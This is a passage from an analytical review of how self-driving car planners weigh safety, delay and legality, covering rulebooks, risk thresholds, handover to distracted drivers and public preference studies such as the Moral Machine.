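expected utility of a = Σ p(road) × p(human's response | a) × p(s | a, response, road) × u(a, s)

The second probability is harder to estimate. Ríos Insua and Naveiro use adversarial risk analysis, in which the car models the human's decision and treats whatever it doesn't know as uncertain. Game theory would usually assume instead that both drivers are perfectly rational and know each other's preferences. The car assumes that the human cares only about her own safety and journey time. Her weighting of the two and her aversion to risk are unknown, so the car draws possible values at random, works out her best response for each draw, and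 counts how often each response occurs. For a case with one person in each vehicle and one pedestrian at risk, the car made these predictions.

| Automated car's action | Human accelerates | Human slows down | Human changes lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes lane | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| Stays | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency manoeuvre | 2.4% | 2.7% | 94.9% |

The researchers then ran the interaction many times on dry and wet roads, without telling either driver the true state of the surface.

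| Road | Changes lane | Stays | Major accident | Minor accident | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 5% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 68.3% |
| Wet | 5% | 95% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 96.7% |

On the dry road, 68% of interactions are safe, but almost one in three ends in an accident and almost one in six kills people in both vehicles. Ríos Insua and Naveiro's comment that the interaction is safe most of the time is technically true here, but it understates the risk. The wet road is much safer only because the car seldom changes lane on it.

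The figures all fit a simple pattern in which staying in lane is always safe, a lane change on a dry road has a one-in-six chance of each kind of accident, and a lane change on a wet road has a one-in-three chance of each. For example, 95% of one sixth is 15.8%, and 5% of one third is 1.7%. If the figures were produced this way, the accident rates are round numbers that the researchers chose, and they don't measure how dangerous real lane changes are.

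Invented odds are fine for demonstrating a method, but the car's choice then reveals something about its preferences. It could have stayed in its lane safely, and it changed lane anyway. Let *G* be the utility it gains from a successful lane change, *L* the utility it loses in a major accident and *l* the utility it loses in a minor one, all compared with staying. If its own estimates match the odds on the dry road, it prefers to change lane only when:

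(2/3)G > (1/6)L + (1/6)l

If a minor accident is also worse than staying, *L* must be less than four times *G*. A crash that kills people in both vehicles then counts for less than four successful lane changes, which no passenger would accept. The method for predicting the human driver may be sound, but the utility function needs different weights before anyone uses it to drive.

Naveiro, Ríos Insua and Caballero (2024), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Automated Lane-Changing in Heterogeneous Traffic*, extend the model to other traffic scenes and to different assumptions about how rational the human driver is. They also point out that modelling another driver's decision takes computing power, which the car has to divide between perception and decision-making.

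### Handing control to a distracted driver

Some automated cars can also pass the decision to the person in the driver's seat. When a level 3 car expects to leave its operational design domain, it issues a request to intervene. If the driver is looking at her phone, it faces what Ríos Insua and colleagues call a fundamental dilemma of level 3 and 4 vehicles. Handing over puts a distracted person in charge at a dangerous moment and makes her answer for her own distraction. Keeping control may turn out better, but it leaves software to make life-or-death decisions in conditions it was not designed for, and it is unclear who would then be liable. (The dilemma is milder at level 4, where the car must be able to reach a safe stop without help.)

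In the model, the car forecasts the road and the driver's state a few seconds ahead, typically in ten half-second steps. If the car is likely to leave its domain, it compares the expected utility of automated and manual driving. If manual driving scores higher, it asks the driver to take over. If automated driving scores higher, the car is still close to its limits, so it enters an emergency mode that optimizes only for safety and stops the car as soon as it can.

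The simulation divides a single-lane road into cells, some containing rocks or puddles. Hitting a rock subtracts 100 points and skidding subtracts 10. Crossing a cell at speed 1, 2, 3 or 4 adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 points respectively, and every cell crossed in automated mode adds another 0.1 for comfort. Only a human can drive at speed 4. An attentive driver sees a puddle five cells ahead, while a distracted one does not see it at all. The automated system detects it one cell ahead, which is enough time to slow down.

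A simplified case shows how to resolve the dilemma with these numbers. The road has four clear cells followed by a puddle, and a handover takes no time. The attentive driver slows to speed 1 for the puddle, and the automated system slows to speed 2, at which it does not skid. The distracted driver hits the puddle at full speed and has an 85% chance of skidding.

| Who drives | Four clear cells | Puddle | Total |
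|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 4 × 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Distracted driver | 4 × 0.5 | 0.5 − 8.5 | −6.0 |
| Automated system | 4 × 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

If *d* is the probability that the driver is distracted, manual driving scores 2.1 − 8.1*d*. This exceeds 1.9 only when *d* is below 2.5%, so the car hands over only if the driver is almost certainly paying attention. Even a 25% chance of a puddle in the fifth cell raises the limit on *d* to 21%.

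The attentive driver scores higher here because she drives faster. At the automated system's top speed, she would score only 1.3 and the car would never hand over control. In this example, then, the car hands control to a human at a dangerous moment to shorten the trip, which is surely not what its designers intended.

In the simulation, fixed thresholds can overrule the utility comparison. The car keeps control if it estimates a probability above 90% that the driver is distracted. Between 50% and 90%, it sounds a warning but still hands over if manual driving has the higher utility. Once the driver has control, the car takes it back when the probability passes 75%. It could therefore hand over to a driver with an 80% probability of being distracted and take control back almost immediately. These thresholds are part of the car's preferences, although they are not in its utility function.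 Ríos Insua and colleagues treat them as given but note that they strongly affect how much risk everyone bears.

The researchers simulated 1,000 roads of 1,000 cells each. Every crash happened in manual mode with a distracted driver, so they concluded that human error, not the self-driving features, caused the accidents. The set-up guaranteed most of that result. The automated system always detects a rock three cells ahead, never moves more than three cells in one step, and changes speed instantly, so it cannot hit one. The software had also given control to the drivers who crashed. When the researchers made the car slower to request help and quicker to take back control, crashes and skids fell substantially.

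As puddles became more common, average utility first fell and then rose. It rose because the car recognised more often that the driver would do badly, and so abandoned more of its requests.

The model can also learn from a driver's record. After each handover, the car compares her driving with its prediction. If she falls short by an average of μ, the car can replace each utility *u*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with u^(1/(1+μ)), which makes it more risk-averse. Suppose a handover has an even chance of a utility of 0 or 1, while keeping control has a certain utility of 0.4. Without the adjustment, the car hands over because the expected utility of doing so is 0.5. If μ = 1, the utility of keeping control rises to √0.4, or about 0.63, while the expected utility of a handover stays at 0.5, so the car keeps control. The simulation did not include this adjustment.

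### Minutes against a life

Each of these models puts lives and minutes on one scale, and many people object to that in principle. If the weight on a life is finite, however large, enough saved minutes will outweigh it. In the earlier overtaking example, a second of delay counted as −1 and an injury as −50 million. Spread over a million and a half rides, 50 million seconds is about 33 seconds per ride. A planner with those weights would therefore accept one person's injury to avoid delaying every ride by 34 seconds, even though no passenger's complaint is remotely as serious as the injured person's.

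The objection that enough delay can outweigh an injury is not quite right for a single trip. If trip duration has a bounded scale and a weight of 0.1, delay can lower utility by at most 0.1, however late the passenger is. A certain injury to someone outside the car might lower it by 0.8, so no delay on that trip could outweigh it. But the car nearly always chooses between a delay and a small chance of injury, and it makes this choice repeatedly. Over many trips, the total delay avoided can still outweigh an injury.

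People already accept some risk of death in exchange for time and convenience. They drive to the shops when they could walk, and they overtake tractors. Towns don't lower every speed limit to walking pace, although doing so could prevent many deaths. If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million and an hour of delay at $20, one expected death is equivalent to 710,000 hours, or 81 years, of delay. Giving life infinite weight would not be more humane in practice. The planner would ignore time and comfort whenever two options differed in risk by even one in a trillion, so it would never set off if the car were allowed to stay parked.

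This reply works best for small risks that people choose for themselves, and an oncoming driver has no say in someone else's overtaking. A price for small risks also does not carry over to large ones. A person may accept a one-in-ten-million chance of death for $1.42, but hardly anyone would accept certain death for $14.2 million. Expected utility multiplies by probability, so it assumes the same rate at every level of risk. A finite weight is therefore easy to defend for ordinary overtaking, where every risk is tiny, provided that the risks do not keep falling on the same people. It is much harder to defend in an emergency, when the planner can already identify who is likely to be hurt.

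## Ranking the objectives instead of weighing them

Engineers can rank the objectives and rule out trade-offs between ranks, instead of setting an exchange rate between minutes and injuries. The simplest ranking is a lexicographic order. The planner compares two trajectories on the top objective and picks the better one, however badly it does on everything else. It compares them on the second objective only if they tie on the first. If avoiding injuries ranks above saving time, no number of saved minutes can outweigh an injury.

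### Rulebooks

A lexicographic order requires ranking every pair of objectives, even pairs on which nobody has a settled view, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced a looser structure, the rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

A rule in this sense is a function that scores each outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for more severe violations. The score has to be useful even when the car must break the rule. If a rule for a 45 km/h limit scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score however soon it slows down, so Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred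 to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when the car can't avoid hitting someone.

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, which is a relation of the form "at least as important as". Every rule is at least as important as itself, and if A is at least as important as B, and B as C, then A is at least as important as C. The preorder need not cover every pair. One rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or they may be incomparable. Trajectories inherit their order from the rules:

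x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher rule.

In this version of the cyclist example, there is no oncoming traffic, but a van is close behind the automated car. The top rule scores harm to people. Two incomparable rules rank below it, one against crossing the centre line and one requiring 1.5 metres of clearance to the cyclist. The harm figure is invented.

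| Trajectory | Harm to people (top rule) | Distance over the line | Shortfall in clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.9 m |
| Move over the line | 0 | 0.9 m | 0 |
| Brake hard, and the van runs into the car | 2 kJ | 0 | 0 |

Hard braking ranks below both of the others, despite its perfect scores on the two lower rules. Squeezing past and moving over cannot be compared, because each is worse than the other on one rule and not better on any higher rule. This is different from being equally good. Squeezing past with a shortfall of 0.8 metres would be better than squeezing past with a shortfall of 0.9, but it would still be incomparable with moving over.

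A developer can close the gap by ranking one lower rule above the other. If clearance ranks higher, the car moves over, and if the line ranks higher, it squeezes past. The developer can also give the two rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum. If a metre of missing clearance counts twice as much as a metre over the line, squeezing past has a penalty of 1.8 and moving over 0.9, so the car moves over. Equal rank only permits the merger, and the choice then depends on the weights. Giving all the rules equal rank and merging them returns the developer to a weighted sum, the simplest form of multiattribute utility, while ranking them all one above another, with no ties, produces a lexicographic order.

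Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, treat rules of equal rank differently, comparing trajectories by their worst violation score within the rank. Violation scores of 0.3 and 0.3 then beat scores of 0.4 and 0, although an equally weighted sum would rank the second pair higher. Their planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the rules in the lowest rank, then moves up through combinations of ranks until it finds a feasible trajectory. With ten ranks, there are up to 1,024 combinations. The same search can grade a drive afterwards, failing any trajectory for which the computer finds a better one. This test is harsh because a trajectory fails even if the alternative is only slightly better, and Xiao and colleagues propose a "provisional pass" for such cases.

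Censi and colleagues proved that a developer can add a priority between rules, merge equally ranked rules or add a new rule below all the others without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore publish a partial rulebook and let manufacturers complete it. Adding a rule anywhere else may reverse existing preferences.

A wrong ranking can do more damage than a slightly wrong weight, because the higher-ranked objective takes priority however large the loss on the lower one. In one example rulebook, avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That seems sensible, but the same rulebook would accept a deadly crash caused by someone else to avoid a scrape for which the car would be to blame.

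### Thresholds and tail risk

Before a manoeuvre, the planner has only probabilities, and two trajectories almost never have exactly the same probability of a collision. A strict top rule protecting life therefore decides almost every choice, as an infinite weight on life would, and the lower rules have almost no effect.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, solves this by giving every rule a risk measure and a threshold. The procedure has four steps:

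1. List the ways other road users might behave, with probabilities, and work out how each would respond to each of the car's trajectories.
2. For each trajectory and rule, collect the possible violation scores and their probabilities.
3. Reduce them to one number with the rule's risk measure.
4. Subtract the threshold and replace any negative result with zero. Then compare trajectories as in an ordinary rulebook.

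The risk measure can be the expected score, the worst possible score, or something in between. Value at risk at level α is the lowest score that the outcome stays at or below with probability α or more. It ignores how bad the remaining outcomes are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is roughly the average of those outcomes, so at a level of 99% it is the mean of the worst 1%. In full:

CVaR at level α = the minimum over b of b + E[max(score − b, 0)] / (1 − α)

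In Wongpiromsarn's driving example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 98% chance that nobody steps into the road, a 0.1% chance that someone steps out whatever the car does, a 0.9% chance that someone steps out if the car slows at all (taking this as an invitation to cross), and a 1% chance that someone steps out only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s². The collision score is the square of the impact speed.

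| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Score if so | Expected score | CVaR, 99% | CVaR, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move 1 m sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On expected score, keeping speed is safer than slowing gently, because slowing makes a collision ten times as likely and only a little less severe. CVaR reverses the order only when the tail covers less than about one case in 780. The reversal also depends on the invented figure of 0.9% for pedestrian groups that react to gentle slowing. If the figure were 0.03%, the expected scores would be about the same.

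The remaining rules concern lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. Changing the settings can produce any of the four trajectories.

| Collision measure and threshold | Lane-keeping threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, 0 | 0 | Brake to a stop |
| Expected score, 0 | 1 m | Move sideways |
| Expected score, 0.5 | 0 | Keep speed |
| CVaR at 99.9%, 200 | 0 | Slow gently |

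The top row shows the original difficulty, in which a car with no tolerance for collision risk makes an emergency stop whenever it sees people on a pavement. In the bottom row, gentle slowing is the best choice only if the designer sets the collision threshold to at least 175, which corresponds to hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h. Many human drivers would slow gently here, but the example can reproduce that only with a threshold no regulator would approve. Moving sideways looks harmless because none of the four rules covers collisions with other vehicles. Wongpiromsarn's example was inspired by a crash in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

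The central theorem is that the thresholded rules still form a rulebook, so the resulting order on trajectories is a preorder. This excludes cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and guarantees that any finite set of candidates contains at least one that nothing beats. There may be several such candidates, and the theorem does not guarantee that the probabilities and thresholds are sensible. A further result is that if a rejected trajectory has less excess risk on one rule, the chosen one must do better on some rule that is not lower in priority, in scenarios with nonzero probability. An engineer can cite that rule when explaining the choice to an investigator.

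The drawback of thresholds is that the ranking ignores any extra safety below them. With a threshold of 0.5 on the expected score, trajectories at 0.01 and 0.49 tie on the collision rule, so the car would accept 49 times the risk to save a second. A fleet makes millions of such choices, and limiting the risk of each manoeuvre does not cap the total.

### Finding the best policy in time

Comparing four given trajectories is easy. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, September 2026) addresses the harder problem of searching a continuous range of driving policies when the risks can only be obtained from simulation.

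The method assumes a known limit on how fast each risk can change as the policy changes. It divides the range of policies into boxes and evaluates the policy at the centre of each, which gives upper and lower bounds on the risk for the whole box. It discards boxes that cannot contain the best policy and splits the widest of those that remain. It takes the rules in order of priority, and once some policy meets a rule's threshold, it stops minimising that risk and only filters out policies that exceed the threshold. The search can stop at any time and return a policy with a bound, for each rule, on how far that policy falls short of the best remaining one.

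The driving test was a simulated merge between two cars on a highway, with rules on collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort, in that order of priority. The initial trajectory made the car behind brake 0.28 m/s² harder than the threshold allowed. Within 22 milliseconds, the search found one that met the first three thresholds and was more comfortable.

That time excludes the simulations. The search requested about 370 risk evaluations, each of which could involve 200 simulated merges, and Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to replace the simulations in practice. The bounds also treat the simulated risks as exact, though the paper leaves sampling error to future work. With 200 scenarios, the collision rule's CVaR is the average of the worst ten. A policy that overlapped another car by 15 centimetres in one scenario and stayed clear in the rest would have a CVaR of 1.5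 centimetres, exactly the threshold, and would pass. A collision with a true probability of 1% would be missing from all 200 scenarios about 13% of the time, and the collisions that matter in validation are far rarer.

### Approximating a ranking with steep weights

Most planning software minimises a single number, but no single number can represent a lexicographic order over continuous scores. Suppose one could represent an order that ranks injury risk first and delay second. At each level of risk, the values for no delay and one minute's delay would bound an interval, and intervals for different risks could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. This is impossible, because risk can take any real value in a range, and there are more such values than fractions.

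Very steep weights approximate a ranking, but they are finite, so a large enough reduction in delay will still outweigh some harm. They also make the calculation numerically unstable.

Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, start with mild weights and make them steeper as the search proceeds. After step k, the planner minimises:

r₀ + w₁(k)r₁ + w₂(k)r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the top rule's score. Each weight shrinks towards zero faster than the weight on the rule above it. The usual alternative solves for the top rule first, fixes its score, and then moves to the next rule. That can commit the car too early to a solution that is poor for all the lower-ranked rules.

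On 150 scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic, the two methods tied in 117, and the level-by-level method twice left the road and stopped. In 15 versions of a scene where a car cuts in to join a traffic jam, lexicographic descent was preferable in 13, usually because it changed lane instead of waiting. Averaged over all 15, however, its violation of the collision rule was almost 70 times as large. A strict ranking of those averages would put the level-by-level method ahead. (The count of 13 ignores differences below a small tolerance.)

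The planner also stops long before its weights differ enough to rank the rules strictly. Each driving plan used 480 steps, and under the published schedule each rule then counts only 2.2 times as much as the one below it. The top rule, collision avoidance, counts 22 times as much as the bottom one, lane maintenance. The comparison depends on the units of the scores, but the planner is still weighing the rules against each other. Changing the weights more slowly can make the search more likely to find the best point. In a two-variable test problem, it did so from only 2.5% of starting positions with the fastest schedule and from all of them with the slowest. Even in the limit, the proof guarantees only a stationary point of the top rule, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, so a much better trajectory may exist elsewhere.

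### What human drivers seem to do

In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) searched drone recordings of real traffic for evidence that drivers weigh or rank their objectives. The data covered 1,667 encounters at a signalised intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a crosswalk. They modelled each encounter as a game in which every action has a safety score and a progress score, both between −1 and 1, and asked which preferences would make the driver's actual choice the best one.

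They tested two kinds of preference. A weighing driver adds up the scores with fixed weights. A satisficing driver judges an action by its safety until that exceeds a personal threshold, and by its progress after that, which is a ranking with a tolerance. In their example, a driver waits to turn right while another car approaches at speed. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress; turning scores −0.9 and 1. If *s* is the weight on safety, waiting is the better choice when:

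0.5s + 0.1(1 − s) ≥ −0.9s + (1 − s)

This holds for any *s* of at least 0.39. Had she turned, any lower weight would have explained it.

| Encounters explained, if drivers respond to each other's choices | Weighing | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 100% | 68% |
| Roundabout | 100% | 96.9% |
| Crosswalk | 100% | 100% |

Weighing can account for every choice, but this is weak evidence for it because, as the example shows, some weight will fit almost any single choice. The estimated weights clustered at the extremes, as if drivers cared about either safety or progress and seldom about both. Much of this clustering probably comes from the method, which picks, from all the weights that fit, the one that gives the chosen action the highest score. In the example, that weight is 1 for waiting and 0 for turning. The thresholds looked steadier across situations, but where a range of thresholds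 fitted, the researchers plotted its midpoint, which may have pulled the values together.

Prediction is a better test. Sarkar and colleagues estimated preferences from 80% of the encounters, using the driver's speed and manoeuvre among other things, and predicted actions in the rest. Weighing the objectives predicted actions better at the intersection and the roundabout, while satisficing did better at the crosswalk. Both beat a fixed 50:50 weighting, and a model in which drivers always give way did poorly. The researchers suggest that people satisfice where they are most cautious, and propose controlled experiments to check. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the crosswalk evidence is only 288 encounters from one set of recordings. The hypothesis also describes what drivers do, which may not be what they would want from a machine.

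### Choosing between ranking and weighing

Ranking suits cases where people can agree on a limit but not on how to trade one objective against another. A regulator may find it easier to say how much collision risk a pass may carry than how many minutes a life is worth. Ranking also suits outside review, because an investigator can check the rules one at a time without taking a view on the weights. In an emergency, a ranking with harm to people at the top avoids assigning a value to an identifiable person's life, and it fits the German rule on unavoidable harm.

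Weighing works better for objectives of similar importance that the car constantly trades against each other, such as comfort, fuel and a few seconds of delay. If comfort ranked strictly above delay, the smallest gain in smoothness would justify any amount of delay, which nobody would want. Weighing also works better when estimates are uncertain. Under a ranking with thresholds, a small error in a predicted risk near a threshold can change the choice from driving on to an emergency stop, while in a weighted sum the same error usually matters only if the options already scored similarly.

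A planner can combine ranking with weights by ranking a few groups of rules, setting thresholds on the upper groups and weighing the rules within each group. Collision risk that remains below the threshold should also have a weight in the lowest group, so that the planner still favours the safer of two acceptable trajectories. This means trading risk to life against other objectives again, but only when that risk is within the limit.

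## Estimating preferences from people's judgements

If engineers pick the weights, rankings and thresholds, the whole fleet drives by the engineers' preferences. The alternative is elicitation, in which researchers ask people to choose, rank or rate outcomes and infer a preference model from the answers. The answers depend heavily on what the researchers show people and which replies they allow.

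### Choice experiments

Choice experiments estimate how much weight people give to different attributes of an outcome, such as delay and risk of injury. Researchers describe each outcome by its level on several attributes, ask people which outcome they prefer, and change the levels from one question to the next. They then infer the weights from the pattern of choices. Most people can say which of two outcomes they prefer, even though few could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to spare a cyclist a one-in-a-million chance of injury.

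The usual statistical model is the multinomial logit. It gives each option a value V, which is a weighted sum of its attribute levels, much like the additive utility function. It then assumes that people are more likely to choose options with higher values, but do not always choose the highest:

probability of choosing option i = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + … + e^(Vₘ))

Software searches for the weights in that sum, called coefficients, that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

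Suppose an experiment about passing a cyclist gives a coefficient of −0.02 for each second of delay and −0.4 for each one-in-a-million chance of injuring her. (Both figures are invented.) Passing now adds three in a million to her risk, so its value is −1.2. Waiting 30 seconds adds no risk and has a value of −0.6. The model predicts that 65% of people would choose to wait:

e^(−0.6) / (e^(−0.6) + e^(−1.2)) = 0.65

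The ratio of the coefficients, 0.4/0.02 = 20, means that people would on average accept 20 seconds of delay to spare the cyclist a one-in-a-million chance of injury. If a second of delay counts as −1, an injury counts as −20 million. This is the smaller of the two injury penalties in the earlier overtaking example, the one at which the car pulled out.

Only the ratio of the coefficients can be used as a weight, because their size reflects how consistently people choose as well as how much they care. If both coefficients doubled, the predicted share choosing to wait would rise from 65% to 77%, but the trade-off would still be 20 seconds.

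### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes by far the largest choice experiment on automated vehicles. A website showed visitors a car with failed brakes that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Each session presented 13 of these dilemmas, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

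The dilemmas varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the other factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The gap for age was 49 percentage points, so people spared the young in roughly three out of four dilemmas between young and old characters. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

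The researchers then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin America, plus France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, where people also favoured women and fit characters more strongly. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries were more willing to spare characters of high status.

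Visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars. The huge sample doesn't correct for this self-selection. It reduces the standard error on the age effect to less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the standard error reflects only chance variation. The researchers adjusted the results for demographic differences, and they take the match between their clusters and known cultural groupings as a sign that the data are reliable. This supports the comparisons between countries more than it supports any country's exact percentages.

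For a planner, the bigger limitation is that every outcome was certain, as in the trolley problem. The answers therefore do not show how people trade off small risks against each other or against time, so they cannot be used to set the weights for an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre.

### When people may choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine made people choose between two outcomes, each of which killed somebody. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of adding a third option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how engineers should program self-driving cars, taking one feature at a time. Half had to choose which group the car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

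When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the survey's wording. Only the first two of the three answers contained the word "kill". An equally accurate third answer would be that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second survey, of 843 Americans, their third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), though 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed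 the law. Awad and colleagues point out that the new wording cut support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

They also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after the 13 dilemmas, one for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equality was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status. Most people still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and those crossing legally. But each slider started at an estimate of the person's preference, based on their answers to the dilemmas, which may have kept some people from moving it to the middle.

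The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. People evidently do not want cars to discriminate by sex, fitness or status, even though a forced choice can draw out a preference. Age is the real dispute. About 80% of people in Bigman and Gray's first survey wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while most slider users favoured the young. (German and EU law settles the matter for unavoidable choices between lives, whatever the public prefers.)

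The exchange also exposes a general weakness of forced choices. Researchers can estimate a coefficient for every attribute they show, including one that people think the car should ignore. People who want the car to ignore age can try to answer as if they had not noticed it, but they have no way to say that the car should ignore it.

Equal treatment also does not determine what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. This only excludes those characteristics as reasons, so the car still needs a decision rule. It could choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or always stay on course. Always staying on course is impartial, but it does not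 give people equal chances. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside the path, the woman is killed every time.

Paulo and colleagues offered people each of these rules as the third answer in dilemmas about age, sex and status. Staying on course was the most popular, ahead of the random choice that several earlier papers had suggested. This preference is hard to apply to normal driving, because a planner that chooses a new trajectory many times a second has no obvious "inaction". Keeping the present clearance to a cyclist is as much a choice as changing it.

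### Which attributes people think matter

The Moral Machine's designers chose its nine factors themselves. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) started with attributes adapted from medical ethics and let participants criticise and extend the list. These attributes included physical harm, psychological harm, and "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life. The researchers showed pairs of traffic scenarios to 100 people recruited on a university campus. In the critical version, harm was likely, as when a car with failed brakes approached two pedestrians. In the non-critical version, the car might only have to position itself between them on a narrow road.

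Participants rated the relevance of every attribute from 1 to 5, explained their ratings, and proposed missing attributes. Their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. About half of the participants thought the original list was complete.

| Attribute | Critical scenarios | Non-critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
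| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Legality and damage to the car matter more when nobody is likely to be hurt, so a preference model built only from crash dilemmas would undervalue both in everyday driving. Physical harm scored 4.61 and arrival time 1.99, but these ratings are not weights. They do not make physical harm 2.3 times as important, because raters did not have to give up one for the other. Such ratings help to decide which factors to include, and a choice experiment can then estimate the trade-offs between them.

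### Drawings and animations

People can rate the same scenario differently when it is presented in a different form. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues showed 103 people black-and-white schematic drawings and another 101 people 3D colour animations of the same scenes. Both groups also read a short description.

In non-critical scenarios, the average rating for damage to the car fell from 3.8 with drawings to 3.1 with animations, while the rating for physical harm rose from 3.6 to 3.8. In critical scenarios, the rating for the pedestrian's moral responsibility for the danger rose from 3.1 to 3.6. Gros and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards utilitarian thinking, in which people focus on reducing harm.

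A simpler explanation is that the animations made the scenes look more dangerous. Of the people who saw drawings, 60% recognised the non-critical scenarios as such, compared with 50% of those who saw animations. People who saw animations also gave higher ratings to social status, which has little to do with reducing harm. The researchers recruited the two groups about a year apart and did not assign people to them at random, and the formats differed in colour, depth and viewpoint as well as movement. The study is good evidence that presentation matters, but it cannot show which feature caused the change or which format brings out people's real preferences.

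### An ethical goal function

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) fitted a logit model in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. An ethical goal function is a utility function whose attributes and weights come from the public's moral judgements. The experiment used six attributes with four levels each: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. These give 4,096 possible outcomes and more than eight million pairs, so software selected 30 informative choice tasks. The 89 participants, mostly Dutch university students, each answered 24 of these tasks, choosing one of two actions or neither.

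The resulting function first sorts outcomes into low harm (no harm or a minor injury) and high harm (a serious injury or death), and always ranks low harm above high harm. If two outcomes are in the same group, it compares them using logit coefficients estimated for that group.

The ranking is plausible, but the main experiment did not test it. Every task offered either two low-harm or two high-harm outcomes, because the researchers expected that mixing them would mask the effects of the other attributes. They instead based the first stage on the behaviour of ten participants in a pilot study.

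The coefficients show how priorities changed with the stakes. A larger negative number means that people tried harder to avoid the outcome.

| Feature of the outcome | High harm | Low harm |
|---|---|---|
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim has no responsibility for the danger | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| Severe breach of traffic law by the car | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 |

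The high-harm model contains a disturbing trade-off between harm and legality. A serious injury has a coefficient of 0.46 and a death −0.70, so replacing the injury with a death lowers the score by 1.15 (calculated from unrounded coefficients). A severe breach of traffic law lowers it by 1.87 compared with legal driving. If everything else is equal, the function therefore ranks killing someone while driving legally above seriously injuring someone while severely breaking the law. Even if the death also brought severe trauma instead of moderate, the reduction would rise only to 1.70. The first stage does not prevent this, because both outcomes count as high harm.

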